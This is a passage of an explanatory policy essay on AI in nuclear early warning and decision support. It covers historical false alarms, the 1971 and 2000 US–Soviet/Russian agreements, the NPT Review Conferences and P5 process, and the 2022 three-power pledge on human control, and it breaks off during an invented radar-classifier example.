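# The Five-Power Process and the NPT Review Conferences as Venues for Norms on AI in Nuclear Warning

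## What early warning and decision support are, and how the two forums work

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has about 190 parties. Five of them are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five powers, known as the P5, are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. They discuss nuclear weapons with the other parties at the treaty's Review Conferences, normally held every five years, and among themselves in the P5 process, an informal dialogue that began in 2009.

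By the mid-2020s, artificial intelligence had become a subject of nuclear diplomacy. Governments discussing it have focused on the decision to launch, which they agree a human should make, and have said less about the early warning and decision support that come before it. Early warning consists of the satellites, radars, software and people that detect a possible missile attack and judge whether it is real. Decision support consists of the tools and staff work that turn warning and intelligence into an assessment and a list of options for a leader. Both are part of nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond, and send orders to nuclear forces.

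### From a detection to an order

The fullest public accounts of the chain are American. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows it through an imagined Russian first strike, and *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes its parts one by one. Because much of the system is secret, both rely on open documents and some inference.

The first sign of an attack would probably come from satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust and send the data to the ground almost at once. Software compares the signal with preset thresholds and raises an alert if it crosses them.

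Ground radars contribute later because they cannot detect a missile until it has climbed above the horizon. According to Saltini and colleagues, the United States requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, such as a satellite and a radar, before it issues an alert. The military calls this dual phenomenology. The reasoning is that whatever fools a heat sensor is unlikely to fool a radar at the same time and place.

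Officers then have to decide whether to believe the alert. It goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where staff check it against other sources. Meanwhile, decision-support software calculates trajectories, probable points of impact and the time left, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases.

If the officers cannot dismiss the alert, they open a series of conference calls, each with more senior people on the line. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on the website of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, describes the levels as they stood around 1980. At the lowest level, duty officers held 1,500 to 2,000 Missile Display Conferences a year, and judged fewer than 100 of the events behind them to be possible threats to North America. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in people as senior as the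 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could send up airborne command posts. A Missile Attack Conference would bring in the president, but nobody had convened one up to 1980. Hays describes much the same levels today, with a last conference to oversee the sending of orders.

During such a call, the president picks from a library of prepared strike options, to which US Strategic Command can add options adapted to the crisis. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with the war plans and communication equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card that he keeps on or near him. The Pentagon turns his choice into a short encrypted message and sends it by radio, satellite and aircraft. The crews, always working in groups of at least two, check the message's codes before they act. Bombers can still turn back after that, but land-based missiles cannot.

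All of this has to happen during the missile's flight. Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. The leader has only the time left after the sensors have detected the attack, officers have assessed it and the conferences have been held. How much this matters depends on the state's plans. Launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack and before it lands, relies entirely on the warning data, while a state that waits for the first detonations relies on that data much less. The United States is deliberately ambiguous about whether it would launch on warning.

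### Where machine learning could enter

Much of the American warning and decision chain already runs on software. Saltini and colleagues list algorithms that characterise threats from raw sensor feeds, automatic reporting on the readiness of nuclear forces, programs that show leaders their options and the consequences, and tools that compose the emergency message once a human has decided. Machine learning would mostly take over or extend these functions. It could look for launches in infrared data, merge satellite and radar tracks into one picture, separate warheads from decoys, recommend a course of action, and keep generating and re-ranking strike options as new intelligence arrives. Patterns that a model has learned from data are much harder to inspect than a fixed threshold, which an officer can look up, especially in a crisis.

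Experts disagree on how far this has gone. Saltini and colleagues thought in July 2025 that the integration of advanced AI was very likely under way. Part of their evidence is OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with American nuclear weapons laboratories, which is research at some distance from warning operations. Their stronger evidence is the testimony of General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. In September 2025, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, found no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, though he called its arrival in neighbouring systems "all but certain". The two judgements are closer than they look, because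 much depends on which systems one counts as nuclear.

Hays argues that AI, if people design and operate it correctly, could make warning data clearer, which would leave time for longer conferences among more people. He also raises a problem that algorithms cannot solve. The United States is adding many cheaper satellites to the few it has formally certified for nuclear warning, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give the uncertified data when the question is whether to wake the president.

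### The alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet chain differed from the American one. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs it from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, since almost no documents on the incidents are public. A satellite alarm went to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces, then to the General Staff, whose duty officer could open a call with the political and military leadership. If those on the call agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels that a launch order would need, because in peacetime the forces were physically unable to carry one out. The leaders could order a launch only after the General Staff had confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear detonations on Soviet territory.

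Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellite control centre at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow. The satellite system, Oko, had formally entered service the previous December. It reported a missile launch from the United States. Within a few minutes it had reported five launches in all, and the alert had changed to one of missile attack. The alarm appears to have travelled automatically up to the General Staff. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. But the operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and they saw no launch there. Petrov reported to the army command centre that the alarm was false.

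Nobody has published a minute-by-minute log of that night, but we can roughly reconstruct the timing. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that Soviet ground radars could give up to 15 minutes of warning and that the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. The radars therefore could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack for about the first 15 minutes, and Petrov made his judgement during that time. According to *Nuclear false alarm* in Physics Today, the radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

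(Podvig, a co-author of the 2000 article, has since written that the satellites could not lengthen the time for a decision, because the Soviet Union had no forward radars to match them. Where a state insists on two kinds of sensor, the slower one sets the pace.)

Sunlight probably caused the alarm. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite, the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line when it sounded, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. This is their reconstruction, but it fits the official investigation, which reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

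Podvig thinks the danger is "somewhat exaggerated" in popular accounts, which credit Petrov with averting a nuclear war. Alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, he finds no sign that anyone there was considering action, and a warning alone could at most have prompted the preliminary command. That seems right for the Soviet procedure of 1983, but it offers less reassurance about procedures that would allow a launch before impact, an option Russia's published doctrine has mentioned since 2020.

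Throughout that night, the Soviet Union would have been keeping a promise that only humans decide on launch. People staffed each level, and no machine had authority to fire. Yet the machines gave those people a false warning, and the equipment check had found no fault. The correction came from things outside the algorithm: the raw picture, Petrov's belief that the Americans would never open a war with a handful of missiles, and his distrust of a new system known for false alarms. A modern operator may have less to draw on, because a fused display can hide the raw picture and operators will come to trust a system that is nearly always right.

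Human operators do not always make the correction, either. On 3 June 1980 a faulty 47-cent chip corrupted the messages that NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command, sent to other command centres. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles at 2:25 in the morning and 200 eighteen seconds later. At 2:27 the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. At 2:28 NORAD gave the all-clear, since no sensor had detected anything. Yet at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer raised the matter to a Threat Assessment Conference, and two minutes later an airborne command post of the Pacific Command took off. The conference closed at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading, which is about as long as an intercontinental missile needs to arrive. The operators had direct sensor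 data that showed no attack, and still gave great weight to the wrong numbers on a screen. The post concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". That is too strong, since no one came near a launch, but it is a fair warning against assuming too much from the phrase.

Shanahan argues that an agreement that AI must not authorise or carry out a launch, such as the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, deals with the danger that is easiest to see and prohibit, but does not address the false confidence that AI may create in the information behind the decision. Errors can pass from one connected system to another, people under stress tend to over-trust machines, and leaders may not know that a model shaped the report in front of them. The promise that the United States, the United Kingdom and France made in 2022 goes further on paper, since it covers actions critical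 to "informing" a decision on nuclear use as well as "executing" it.

### The NPT Review Conference

Analysts at Chatham House used the 1983 alarm as a case study and suggested that its lessons could inform discussions in the NPT review process. The process runs in five-year cycles. The parties normally hold a Preparatory Committee session in each of the three years before a Review Conference, as they did in 2023, 2024 and 2025 for the 2026 conference. A Review Conference lasts about four weeks.

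The draft rules and agenda for the 2026 Review Conference, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), divide the treaty among three Main Committees. Main Committee I covers disarmament and security assurances (promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none), and text on nuclear warning would naturally start there. Main Committee II covers safeguards and nuclear-weapon-free zones, and Main Committee III covers peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Plenary and Main Committee meetings are normally public, with summary records. The subsidiary bodies, which the committees set up for particular issues, meet in private and normally without recordings, so an outsider can often see that a sentence has been removed from a draft but not who removed it.

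The review conference works by consensus in practice, although its rules allow a vote. Rule 28 requires every effort at consensus on matters of substance. If that fails, the president must put off a vote for 48 hours and keep trying, after which two thirds of those voting can adopt the text, provided that they make up at least a majority of the participating states. The parties have never adopted a final document this way, presumably because a majority that outvoted the nuclear-weapon states on nuclear warning would be left with a text rejected by the only governments able to carry it out. In practice, therefore, any single party can block the result. The conferences of 2000 and 2010 agreed on substantive outcomes, and those of 2005, 2015 and 2022 did not.

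The commitments in a final document are political and create no new legal duty by themselves, but they last. The 2026 agenda still required the committees to take into account the decisions of 1995, the Final Document of 2000 and the follow-on actions of 2010. A final document can also arguably carry a little legal weight, because international law allows later agreements among all the parties to a treaty to be considered when interpreting it, and a passage that every party has accepted is at least evidence of such an agreement.

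### The P5 process

The five-power dialogue has almost none of this formal structure. It has no secretariat, founding treaty or published rules, and it acts only when all five governments agree. They take turns as chair, and the chair convenes the meetings and steers the agenda. The public record consists mainly of occasional joint statements and what individual governments choose to say afterwards. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether the five discussed a subject such as AI in warning, let alone what each said.

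The five-power process suits the subject in some ways. Officials may speak more freely about warning systems to four counterparts than to 190 delegations, and it is easier to get five states to sign something. But the process depends heavily on relations among the five and on the chair's energy, and no permanent staff keeps records from one chair to the next. The NPT is only somewhat better off. The UN provides staff for its conferences, but when the chair of a 2023 working group proposed recognising the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as the treaty's permanent secretariat, he did so without the parties' agreement.

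### What each kind of text commits

These forums produce four kinds of text, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. None is legally binding in itself.

| Text | Who must agree | Whom it commits |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, submitted to an NPT meeting | Its authors | The authors alone, and only where they promise something |
| National report to the NPT parties | One government | That government, to its own account of what it does |
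| Joint statement by the five powers | All five | The five, politically |
| Final document of a Review Conference | All parties, by consensus | All parties, politically; later conferences return to it |

The order of the first two rows, the working paper and the national report, is open to argument. Any party can submit a working paper on any subject, whereas the parties agreed in 2010 that they should report, and others can hold a report against the state that wrote it. But a working paper can contain an explicit "we will", while a report is mostly descriptive. The three-power promise of 2022 is a firm commitment made in a working paper, the form ranked weakest of the four.

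States could also include more in their national reports. The same working-group chair proposed a standard template for the nuclear-weapon states, with eight headings that range from modernisation plans to stocks of fissile material. None of the headings mentions warning systems by name, but a state could describe its safeguards on warning software under the one that covers measures against "unintended, unauthorized or accidental use".

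Four nuclear-armed states are outside both forums. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the parties have avoided ruling on whether the withdrawal took effect. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so none of the four could join and keep its arsenal. Under rule 44, a state that has never joined may ask for observer status, which lets it attend open meetings and circulate documents but not vote. It is unclear whether the rule covers North Korea, which did join. The P5 process has no comparable arrangement. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so they are among the cases where Hays puts warning time in single-digit minutes, yet a text from either forum would not commit either country.

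## 1971 to January 2022: earlier promises on warning and the start of the five-power process

The oldest promise still in force about warning systems dates from 30 September 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. According to the introduction in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), the two governments thought it conceivable that a technical malfunction, a human failure, a misinterpreted incident or an unauthorised action could start a nuclear war despite every precaution. They discussed this risk during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the first limits on their missiles in 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), one group of delegates worked on exchanging information during a nuclear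 incident, and another on improving the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

### The 1971 agreement

The agreement has nine short articles and no end date. In Article 1, each government undertakes to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, "as it deems necessary". Article 2 requires the owner of a weapon that might detonate in an accident to try to disarm or destroy it. Under Article 3, each side must notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, provided that the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two. Article 4 requires advance notice of missile launches that will leave national territory in the other party's direction. Urgent messages go over the hotline.

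In effect, Article 3 requires the government with the alarm to call the suspected attacker, who can then answer before anyone acts. But each government judges for itself whether an event is dangerous enough to report, and one that suspects a real attack has a motive to hide what its sensors can detect. The wording also covers detections and interference but seems to leave out faults inside the warning computers. When a faulty chip caused American displays to show incoming missiles in June 1980, no sensor had detected an object, so Washington could have argued that it did not have to notify Moscow.

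There seems to be no public record of a notification under Article 3. Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter about a false alarm that test data on a NORAD computer set off in November 1979, but American newspapers had already reported it. The Soviet alarm of September 1983 looks like the kind of event the negotiators had in mind, since satellites had reported objects and the alert had reached the General Staff. Nobody has published evidence that Moscow told Washington, and the incident became public only in the 1990s. Perhaps the risk had passed before anyone could draft a message, because Petrov dismissed the alarm within minutes. If so, the duty to notify is of little use in cases that human operators handle well.

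Advance notice of launches has a much better record. The United States and the Soviet Union set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987 to carry such messages, and in 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Russian Life (2009) reprints the 1988 text, which also reaffirms their obligations under the 1971 agreement. A launch notice is routine and takes little effort to send, and the other side can easily check it with its own radars. The Soviet Union also signed shorter agreements on nuclear accidents with France in 1976 and with the United Kingdom in 1977.

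### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a multi-stage rocket rising from a region where an American submarine might fire a missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. It is uncertain how close he came to a decision, since accounts rest largely on that remark and later interviews.

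Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. A treaty between governments could not easily have fixed this failure within the Russian government. The American–Soviet agreements did not apply because Norway was not a party to them.

According to the Cato Institute's *Reducing a Common Danger*, Russia still had a working fleet of warning satellites in 1995, which helped to dispel a false alarm from its radars by reassuring its leaders that no attack was under way. The satellites had raised the false alarm in 1983, so the two incidents are a good argument for keeping both kinds of sensor. The satellite fleet had decayed by the early 2000s, and *Reducing a Common Danger* warned that Russia might launch its missiles if another false alert occurred.

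### The joint warning centre that never opened

Yeltsin and President Clinton responded by agreeing in Moscow in September 1998 to share their countries' warning data. The first version of the idea was a temporary centre in Colorado Springs, created because of a software problem. Many computers stored years as two digits, and officials feared that warning systems might fail or produce false data when 1999 became 2000. The US defence secretary, William Cohen, announced the arrangement in Moscow in September 1999. SpaceDaily reported that the American military would give Russian observers missile warning information and real-time reports of other unsettling events, such as airspace violations that the computer problem might cause. Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado over the new year. This was the closest any two nuclear powers came in this period to an arrangement on faulty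 warning software.

On 4 June 2000, Clinton and the new Russian president, Vladimir Putin, signed an agreement to create a far more ambitious permanent centre in Moscow, the Joint Data Exchange Center. The text, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), opens with the need to prevent a missile launch caused by a false warning. Officers from both countries would staff the centre in joint shifts, under two heads with equal rights. Each side would supply processed data from its satellites and radars, in near real time if possible. For a ballistic missile, the data would include the time and area of launch, the missile's general class and direction, and the expected time and place of impact.

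The centre was to cover every American and Russian ballistic missile launch, all launches of space rockets, and third states' ballistic missiles that could threaten either side or create an "ambiguous situation". A research rocket like the Norwegian one is neither a ballistic missile nor a space launcher, but each side could add information on other launches. The memorandum names Article 3 of the 1971 agreement as one reason to do so. Each side could also report falling spacecraft and experiments that might disrupt warning equipment. Most importantly, Article 2 gave the centre the task of resolving ambiguous situations efficiently. Russian and American officers would have done this at neighbouring desks, comparing what their two systems showed.

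The parties would certify the hardware and software installed in the centre, taking account of American technical standards and Russian law. They would run a test period of up to 100 days, correct the faults they found, and extend the exchange in phases. No other text of the period has comparable provisions on the computers on which warning depends, but these covered only the centre's equipment and not each country's own warning system.

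The design was also limited because neither side would reveal which sensors its data came from. A Russian officer would have received the Americans' conclusion without the evidence behind it. If he suspected an American attack, he would have had little reason to believe a report that American sensors had seen no launch. The exchange would therefore have worked best for third-country launches and for helping the two staffs get to know each other in quiet times.

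The building was to be a renovated schoolhouse north of Moscow. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) put the cost at $7 million and the completion date at June 2001, but the building never opened. The memorandum had left taxes and customs duties for later agreement, and its Article 15 barred construction, apart from design work, until the parties had also settled who would pay for any damage. A news report from 2001, available on the Fox News website (2015), named taxes and liability as the obstacles and added that the project lost momentum as Clinton left office and President Bush reviewed policy towards Moscow. Admiral James Ellis, then the head of US Strategic Command, gave a similar account in Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*, listing cost-sharing as well as liability among the unresolved issues. The memorandum had divided the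 costs equally, so the disagreement over cost-sharing must have been about what counted as a cost.

These were small obstacles for a project meant to prevent an accidental nuclear war, and two determined governments could very likely have removed them. The change of administration probably mattered more than the tax question. An American Academy of Arts and Sciences study group later examined the plan's technical, administrative and political limits, and the Academy's *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance* describes the centre as "potentially pathbreaking, yet currently non-operational". In July 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev spoke of reviving the plan, but the memorandum's ten-year term ran out in June 2010 with no centre in Moscow.

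### What the Review Conferences promised in 2000 and 2010

About two weeks before Clinton and Putin signed their memorandum, the parties to the NPT finished their Review Conference in New York. In its *Final Document* (2000), they agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. One part of the ninth step calls for the nuclear-weapon states to take "concrete agreed measures" to further reduce the operational status of their nuclear weapons, meaning how quickly crews could fire them. The steps do not cover warning systems.

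Alert levels bear on warning because a state that cannot fire within minutes has no reason to act on a warning within minutes. Lowering them therefore makes a false alarm less dangerous, even if the sensors stay the same. The Acronym Institute's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, an analysis by a British disarmament group, traces the pressure for such measures to the non-aligned states and the New Agenda, a coalition that included Brazil, Ireland, South Africa and Sweden. They got the phrase, but without a date, a number or a definition. The analysis also noted that France and particularly China had not wanted to reveal information on their nuclear forces, which made progress hard to judge.

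The 2010 conference returned to the subject in Action 5 of its action plan, which called on the five to engage with one another "promptly" on several matters, including reducing the risk of accidental use of nuclear weapons. On alert levels, it asked them only to consider the "legitimate interest" of non-nuclear-weapon states in further reducing operational status in ways that promote international stability and security. This was weaker than the position in 2000, when the parties had wanted agreed measures.

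The parties agreed by consensus on only part of the 2010 text, the conclusions and the action plan, which include Action 5. The review of how the treaty had worked was the responsibility of the conference president and reflected his understanding of what had happened, according to a note at the start of the reprint in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Previous Conferences* (2026).

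The action plan called on the five to report on Action 5 to the Preparatory Committee in 2014, and encouraged them to agree on a standard reporting form. All five submitted reports that year under common headings based on the treaty's main subjects: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. But the headings did not require them to give comparable facts, and a working-group chair was still proposing a proper template in 2023.

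Fourteen years after the promise of "agreed" measures on alert levels, the five had only national policies to report. The United Kingdom had said since 1998 that its patrolling submarine was at several days' notice to fire. The United States had decided in 2010 to keep its land-based missiles on alert while investing in command and control that would give the president more time to decide. This was the closest any of them came to a promise about warning and decision support. The 2015 Review Conference was supposed to take stock of all this, but it ended without a final document.

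### The five powers begin to meet, 2009 to 2015

The five-power dialogue began with the verification of disarmament rather than with warning. In February 2008 the British defence secretary, Des Browne, offered to host experts from the five states' nuclear laboratories to discuss how one state could check that another had dismantled its warheads. Officials from the five met in London in September 2009 for a wider conference on confidence-building. In their closing statement they mentioned sharing definitions of nuclear terms and information on doctrines, and co-operating on the response to nuclear accidents, by which they meant physical accidents with weapons or material.

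The five powers' most substantial early product was the *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015). According to the US National Academies, it grew out of a glossary of about 1,000 terms that American and Chinese scientists had compiled. In 2011 the five set up a working group under Chinese leadership, which met in Beijing each September from 2012 to 2014 and published the glossary in English, Chinese, French and Russian. China submitted it to the 2015 Review Conference on behalf of all five (note verbale, Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, 2015).

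The glossary defines 227 terms. The chapter on non-proliferation, most of it about international inspections, takes up 103 of the 182 pages before the appendix. Only one term, "nuclear parity", concerns strategic policy. The glossary defines yellowcake, swipe sampling and fuel assembly, but has no entry for early warning, alert, launch on warning, command and control, or artificial intelligence. Its entries on detection concern seismic and other monitoring of nuclear tests.

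It is not known whether anyone proposed the missing terms. The working group decided everything by consensus, and most of the terms it kept were ones that other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, had already defined. The five stated in the foreword that the glossary has no legal status and does not commit any of them, even politically, to any position. They presented it as a step under Action 5 of the 2010 plan, citing the item on transparency and mutual confidence. They did not claim to have addressed another item in that action, reducing the risk of accidental use.

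This modest result still had some value. Negotiators cannot agree on a duty concerning "early warning" until they know whether the others use the phrase for satellites alone or for the whole chain up to the leader. The five powers showed that they could settle such questions in four languages, though it took them about four years.

### Risk reduction, 2019 to 2021

The dialogue paused after a 2016 meeting and resumed in Beijing in January 2019, when the five agreed to a second round of work on the glossary. They met for this work in Beijing that year and in London in February 2020. The *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) adds 60 terms and deals a little more directly with the use of weapons. Its first entry, "de-target", is defined as a risk-reduction measure in which missile systems are not aimed at any state's territory in peacetime. It also has entries on declaratory policy and on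 the two-person rule, a security practice that prevents one individual from acting alone with sensitive material, but none on warning or AI.

At the London conference of 2020, the five also committed to exchanges on doctrines and risk reduction, and they confirmed this commitment in Paris in December 2021. The European Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts, worked with a French institute on proposals and discussed them with officials of all five states between June 2020 and December 2021. Its *Working paper on strategic risk reduction* proposes a joint declaration against nuclear war and regular exchanges with non-nuclear-weapon states. According to the network's *Getting P5 strategic risk reduction right*, many NATO members without nuclear weapons hoped for concrete five-power measures to reduce the risk of a nuclear exchange on European soil.

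On 7 December 2021 the P5 submitted a joint working paper, *Strategic risk reduction* (2021), to the NPT parties. The paper defines its subject as reducing the risk of nuclear use and of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and it traces that risk to misperception, miscommunication and miscalculation. It names three elements: dialogue, clearer communication, and tools for preventing and managing crises. In the part on crisis tools, it says that states need mechanisms that "increase time for decision-making". It then discusses communication tools and protocols but does not mention the warning systems on which that time depends.

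The paper lists hotlines, military-to-military channels and launch notifications among the measures that already exist, and describes these as bilateral. For the five together it lists the P5 process itself, the glossary, talks on doctrines, political statements and de-targeting. It does not mention early warning, alert levels, command and control, or AI. By then the subject was known, as a commission created by the US Congress had recommended in March 2021 that Washington seek promises from Russia and China to keep nuclear use under human control.

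The five did promise a working group on doctrines and strategic risk reduction, "as separate but related topics", which military as well as diplomatic experts would attend. This was arguably the paper's most useful commitment on warning, since the group would have brought the right officers together.

### The leaders' statement of 3 January 2022

The tenth Review Conference was due to open on 4 January 2022, but the pandemic delayed it to August. The leaders of the five states published their joint statement the day before the planned opening. They affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* (2022), Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Nunn, a former senator, welcomed it as the first time all five had affirmed the principle together.

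Inkstick's *Concrete Measures Matter More Than Words for the P5* was less enthusiastic about the famous line, which would not settle any dispute over arms control, and focused more on the rest of the statement. There, each of the five said it intended to maintain and strengthen its "national measures to prevent unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons". A government could read "unintended use" to include a launch in response to a false alarm, and the measures to include checks on warning software. But the leaders mentioned neither warning systems nor AI, and they left the measures to each state.

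The sentence is close to Article 1 of the 1971 agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each undertook to maintain and improve their own safeguards as they saw fit. After half a century, the five together had got only as far as the agreement's least demanding article, and in softer language, since they "intend" rather than "undertake". Nothing corresponds to Article 3.

### Why the specific duties came from two states

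Of these texts, only the American–Soviet and American–Russian agreements mention missile warning systems, and none mentions AI. One explanation is that larger forums are poorly suited to negotiating technical detail. Warning data is among the most secret information a state holds, and the 2000 memorandum barred either side from passing it to any third state without the other's written consent. Its appendices would probably be very hard to negotiate among five delegations, let alone 190.

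A different explanation is that for most of these fifty years only two countries had much to notify. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, ran the only full warning networks of satellites and radars. Britain relied on the American network, France had no operational warning satellites, and China was still building its system. A five-power version of Article 3 would have given three states a duty they lacked the equipment to perform. If this is the better explanation, the record of 1971 to 2022 is weak evidence about what the five could agree on once more of them have such systems. The evidence does not show which explanation is better, and both are probably true to some degree.

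The Hague Code of Conduct is a partial exception to the pattern. More than 90 states, including the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France but not China, adopted it in 2002 as a political commitment that includes advance notice of ballistic missile and space launches. The Code is outside the NPT and does not cover how states interpret sensor data, but it shows that a large group of states can accept a fairly precise duty to notify when the information is harmless to share.

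De-targeting took another route, and is the only operational measure to have spread from pairs of states to all five. The United States and Russia announced in 1994 that they would no longer aim their missiles at each other. China and Russia made a similar declaration that year, and the United States and China did so in 1998. The five adopted the measure together at the Review Conference in May 2000, included it in their 2021 paper, and reaffirmed it in the leaders' statement. It is also among the least demanding measures available, because crews can restore the targets within minutes and no other state can check whether they have.

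## 2022: the working paper by the United States, the United Kingdom and France

In January 2022 the leaders of the five powers declared together that a nuclear war must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, on 24 February. On 29 July, three days before the postponed tenth Review Conference opened in New York, France, the United Kingdom and the United States used *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to set out how they meant to carry the leaders' statement forward.

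The three-page working paper by the United States, the United Kingdom and France covers subjects from nuclear testing to civil reactors. Paragraph 5 lists nine practices for reducing the risk of nuclear war, which the three governments offered as elements that the Review Conference "could endorse". They evidently hoped that some of the list would reach a final document and so commit all parties to the treaty. The seventh item is the 2022 pledge on human control. Neither that item nor the rest of the paper mentions AI.

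### Time and communication

Two other items on the list bear on warning. In 5(v) the three governments "continue to institute" procedures that allow leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". This describes decision support, in which staff turn incoming reports into options for the leader to weigh. The paper does not define "sufficient", and the missile's flight time sets a limit in any case. Britain can meet the standard easily, because its patrolling submarine is at several days' notice to fire. For an American president deciding whether to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads arrive, "sufficient" might mean a few minutes. The five powers' joint paper of December 2021 had mentioned a need for mechanisms that increase the time for decisions, but here the three governments said only that they would continue to allow enough time.

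In 5(viii) the three states said they were ready to work on secure communication channels among the capitals of all five powers, which they called a "modest step". A government whose warning system raised an alarm could use such a channel to question the suspected attacker, as the 1971 American–Soviet agreement requires. The three did not promise to use the channel for this or any other purpose.

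The verbs in the list vary in strength. The three states "seek" dialogue, "continue" their procedures and "are ready to work" on hotlines. The word "will" appears in only two of the nine items, the promise not to target other states in peacetime and the pledge on human control.

### The pledge, phrase by phrase

In a single sentence, the three governments pledge to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. They describe this as "consistent with long-standing policy".

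With that last phrase, the three governments reassure their militaries that nothing has to change. The phrase also limits how strictly anyone can read the rest. American warning software was already raising alerts without waiting for a person. If the three governments thought this consistent with the pledge, then the pledge cannot require a human to carry out every step and must permit some automation in warning, though how much is an open question.

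The "and" in "control and involvement" commits the governments to both. Control normally means the power to direct or stop something, while involvement can mean only taking part. Since anyone who controls a process is already involved in it, the second word looks redundant. Perhaps the governments wanted a term that would also fit steps such as data processing, where few officers could claim full control. They defined neither word. As of July 2026, states still had no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI tools in nuclear operations, according to *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet by the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

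The promise covers "all actions critical to" a decision on nuclear use, but each government decides which actions are critical. The United States could argue, for instance, that no single sensor report is critical because its procedures require two independent systems to detect an attack before an alert. The false alarm of June 1980 weakens this argument, because bomber crews started their engines although no sensor had detected anything.

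"Informing and executing" are the steps before and after a leader's decision. The three governments did not mention the decision itself, presumably because they took it for granted that a president or prime minister makes it. This was a change of focus from the 2021 report of the US commission on AI, which wanted governments to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", a statement about the decision alone. Of the commitments that the Arms Control Association has collected, the 2022 pledge is the earliest to include the information that reaches the leader.

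The pledge applies to decisions "concerning" nuclear use, a broader category than decisions to launch. That category would seem to include a decision to hold fire after a warning, so the pledge arguably covers the information that leads a government to dismiss an alarm.

### A machine that labels a radar track

The pledge has a broad and a narrow reading. On the broad reading, "informing" covers all of early warning and decision support, and humans must control those steps, which means they can see the evidence, have time to consider it, and have the authority to reject the machine's output. On the narrow reading, an officer who reviews that output and passes it to the leader provides enough human control and involvement.

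In an invented case, a ground radar detects an object climbing above the horizon. A machine-learning classifier, trained on records of past launches and on simulated attacks, labels the track as an incoming missile with 97 per cent confidence. The duty officer has a minute or two to decide whether to alert their superiors.

On the narrow reading, the government keeps its promise if the officer checks that the equipment shows no fault, reads the label and confirms it. The officer may not know why the classifier chose that label. If almost every object rising from that part of the sea in the training data was a missile, because the simulations were about submarine attacks, the classifier might have learned to rely more on the location than on the object. It could then easily mistake something like the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 for a missile.

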